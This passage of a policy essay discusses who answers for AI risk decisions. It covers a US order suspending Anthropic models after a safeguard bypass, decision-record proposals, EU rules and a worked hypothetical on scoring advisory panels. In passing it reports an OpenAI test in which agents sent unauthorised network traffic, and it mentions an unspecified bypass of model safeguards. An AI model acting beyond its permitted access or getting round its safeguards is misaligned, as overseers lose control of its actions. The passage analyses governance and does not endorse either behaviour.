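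In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this workaround had exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts could be accurate, since a letter can name the feared users without giving evidence that the danger has grown.

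Anthropic was losing customers, so its account is not neutral. But the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the public cannot compare what the government's testers found with what Lutnick decided. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* cites a Politico report that Amazon had found the bypass and that the White House had heard about it. It also reports that nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives signed an open letter against the order. The public could therefore read the views of experts who opposed the decision, but not those of any expert who had advised on it.

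On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, in a letter quoted by Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter is admirably clear about who made the decision, but less clear about what had changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it did not elaborate on Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

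Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that he also reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department does not appear to have published the evaluation or any expert advice behind the original order.

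Lutnick could have published who had assessed the risk, how confident they were and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. He could have done so while withholding the full description of the bypass, which would have helped attackers. Emergency orders could take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the minister published reasons. That would keep the speed California lacked, and it would have given Congress something to examine while the models were still offline.

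### Companies as decision-makers

Anthropic itself made the important decisions about Fable until the order arrived. A duty that binds only ministers would miss most of the decisions that AI panels write about.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed that AI companies, along with their funders, regulators and customers, answer three questions in public. They ask who inside the organisation can stop a decision and who answers for letting it go ahead, who outside can check it and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An answer must meet four requirements:

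- It names a person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title.
- It gives the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- It contains a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.
- It describes a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or admits that nobody has.

These four requirements are hard to meet with a press release, but meeting them doesn't show whether a decision was justified. The June order had a named owner, a date and a stop that Lutnick had certainly used. If it had also included a number, such as 18 days of suspension, it would have met all four, and the public still would not have known whether it was justified.

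Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that would fill part of this gap. A company would start the record before it acts. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that a junior engineer could object safely.

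Such a record might have helped in the OpenAI incident. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A record could have shown who heard about the traffic in May and who decided to continue the tests, though it might not have made anyone understand the danger sooner.

Naming one person could make that person a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the record keeps the whole chain of evidence and challenge, and that a review should judge how someone decided rather than the outcome. They mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Executives who expected punishment for every bad outcome might similarly choose whatever was easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of them work on tools for this type of review, which doesn't make the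 idea wrong but is a reason to test it before making it compulsory.

The EU already has a milder version. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power. A warning could then go straight to whoever owns the risk.

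Regulators still have to check what companies tell them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It called for the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

### One warning from start to finish

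Five rules could work together: a named recipient, a reply with reasons by a deadline, a decision record that separates evidence from value judgments, triggers agreed in advance, and later scoring of both the advice and the decision. A hypothetical case shows what each would add.

Suppose a national AI panel learns that people can bypass the safeguards of a popular model and use its agents to attack water companies. The developer says it can fix the fault in 30 days. The panel estimates a 2% chance of a serious attack during those 30 days if the agents stay available, and a 0.5% chance if the developer suspends them. Such an attack would cause $4 billion of harm, and a suspension would cost users $40 million.

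The panel addresses its warning to the digital minister by name and copies in a parliamentary committee and the company executive responsible for the risk, so nobody can later say that it went to the wrong department.

The minister and the panel have already agreed on a trigger. If the panel estimates a chance above 1% a month of an attack costing more than $1 billion, the minister must make a decision within three days and publish a reply within 14. American stock exchanges also set a trigger in advance. For most of the trading day, they pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%. The panel's trigger is deliberately weaker, requiring the minister to make a decision but not dictating what it is. If suspension were automatic, the panel could switch off a product by raising its estimate from 0.9% to 1.1%.

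Next comes the decision record. If r is the reduction in risk, H the harm from an attack and C the cost of suspension, suspending the agents is worthwhile on average when:

r × H > C

Here r is 1.5 percentage points, so suspension would prevent an average of $60 million in harm at a cost of $40 million. Six of the panel's 40 members dissent. They think attackers would quickly switch to another model, much as Anthropic argued in June, and that suspension would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. By their estimate, it would prevent an average of $20 million in harm, which is less than it would cost.

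| Entry in the record | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Suspension cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5% | The 34 panel members in the majority |
| Suspension cuts the risk by only half a point | The six dissenters |
| Suspension costs users $40 million | The minister's economists |
| The repair will take 30 days | The company's named executive |
| How much weight to give a rare disaster compared with certain disruption | The minister |

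If the minister decides against suspension, she has only a few possible reasons. She can side with the dissenters about r, argue that the harm would be below about $2.7 billion, or argue that suspension would cost more than $60 million. She can also say that she puts more weight on certain disruption than on a small chance of disaster. She is entitled to make that value judgment, but she has to make it in her own name.

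The company replies on the same timetable. Its executive either suspends the agents voluntarily or explains why not, and confirms the repair date. If the repair then takes 60 days, parliament knows which executive to question about it.

A reviewer looks at the case six months later. If the agents stayed online and no attack happened, this proves very little, since the panel had put the chance of no attack at 98%. A standard scoring rule such as the Brier score wouldn't help much either. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If the true risk is 2%, a panel that honestly reports 2% will average 0.0196 over many such forecasts, and one that reports 0.5% will average 0.0198. Telling them apart would take a very large number of such cases.

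Reviewers should therefore score the panel on claims that events can settle quickly. For example, the panel might have given an 80% chance that outside testers would reproduce the bypass within ten days. If that was the true chance, a panel that reported it honestly would average a Brier score of 0.16 on such claims, where lower is better, while a panel that always hedged at 50% would score 0.25. Reviewers could see that difference after a few dozen claims. They would judge the minister by whether she replied on time, addressed the main evidence and gave reasons consistent with her other decisions. If she valued the same harm at $4 billion in March and $1 billion in June, someone should ask her to explain the change.

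### Objections to the design

Ministers may reply with boilerplate, especially when their department receives 200 recommendations. The American board's practice of grading replies helps, because journalists and legislators can easily ask about an "unacceptable" grade. Limiting the number of recommendations that require a response also helps. A minister could answer ten in detail, and the panel would have to decide which ten mattered most.

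A duty to respond could also make advice more timid. Panel members who know that a warning will set a three-day deadline and irritate a minister may be tempted to report 0.9% instead of 1.1%. Scoring discourages this only for claims that can soon be checked against events. For other claims, signed minority views would help, because a member who thought the majority had lowered its estimate to stay under the trigger could say so. Requiring the minister to reply to any warning supported by a third of the members, even one below the trigger, would also help. On the EU panel, a third of the members can already authorise a request for information from a company.

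The design leaves every decision with the minister, but this doesn't settle the worry that unelected experts would run the country, because a tired minister may accept advice just to avoid writing an explanation. British law has this flaw, since ministers must publish special reasons when they depart from the committee's advice on the level of a carbon budget but not when they follow it. In the hypothetical case, the minister fills in the same record whether she accepts or rejects the advice. If she suspends the agents, she has to defend the $40 million cost as her own choice and can't say she was following the science.

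Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for climate policy, because a published account of the attack on water companies could serve as instructions. The government could delay publishing the technical details until the repair was finished, and give the full record immediately to legislators with security clearance. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a sensible general rule of classifying the contents of a record but never its existence. But ministers will sometimes use security as an excuse, and a committee of legislators may lack the expertise to notice.

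Such rules are hard to enforce between countries. The General Assembly cannot fine a government for ignoring the UN AI Panel. But international bodies have found ways to make governments respond to recommendations without requiring them to follow them. Members of the International Labour Organization must put its new conventions and recommendations before their national legislatures, normally within a year, even if they don't intend to adopt them. In the UN's reviews of human rights, each country receives recommendations from other countries and says which it supports and which it merely "notes".

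Governments can still refuse to take part. The United States did not attend its scheduled human rights review in November 2025, and it voted against appointing the AI panel. A UN duty to respond would therefore probably not cover the country with the most important AI companies, at least for now. The duty would still be worth having for the 117 countries that voted for the panel. In its 2027 review, the Assembly could ask each of them to name an official who receives the panel's reports, and to publish a two-page reply to the main findings before the next Global Dialogue. A small country could join a regional reply to save work.

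Any national parliament could go further without waiting for the UN by passing a law that requires its government to answer the UN panel within 90 days, as the US Secretary of Transportation must answer the National Transportation Safety Board. This is the most promising route because a parliament can question a minister who misses the deadline.

### Would shared responsibility work better?

The alternative is to make advisers share responsibility for decisions. In the water companies example, if the minister rejected the panel's advice and an attack followed, it would be absurd to blame the 34 members who recommended suspension. Supporters of shared responsibility would presumably say that advisers should answer for a decision only when the minister follows their advice.

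But this gives advisers a strange incentive to offer advice that nobody could follow. If a panel recommended a 30-day suspension, the minister might accept it, and the panel would then share the blame for $40 million of disruption. If it recommended shutting down every AI agent in the country for a year, no minister would agree, and the panel would bear no responsibility.

Scoring estimates would still give experts much of the personal reason to be careful that they have when they share responsibility. Members who repeatedly signed bad estimates would lose their reputations and perhaps their seats, but they would not have to answer for a minister's budget or a company's delay. The chair could still answer for the report as a whole, if the terms of appointment protected honest mistakes.

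Advisers sometimes take part in the decision, and they should answer for that part. When the EU's AI Office acts on an alert, the panel's secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. An expert who voted for an alert might therefore help choose the remedy a month later. The record should list the two roles separately so that, if a company thinks the remedy was excessive, it can challenge the expert's advice on it without reopening the question of whether the alert was right.
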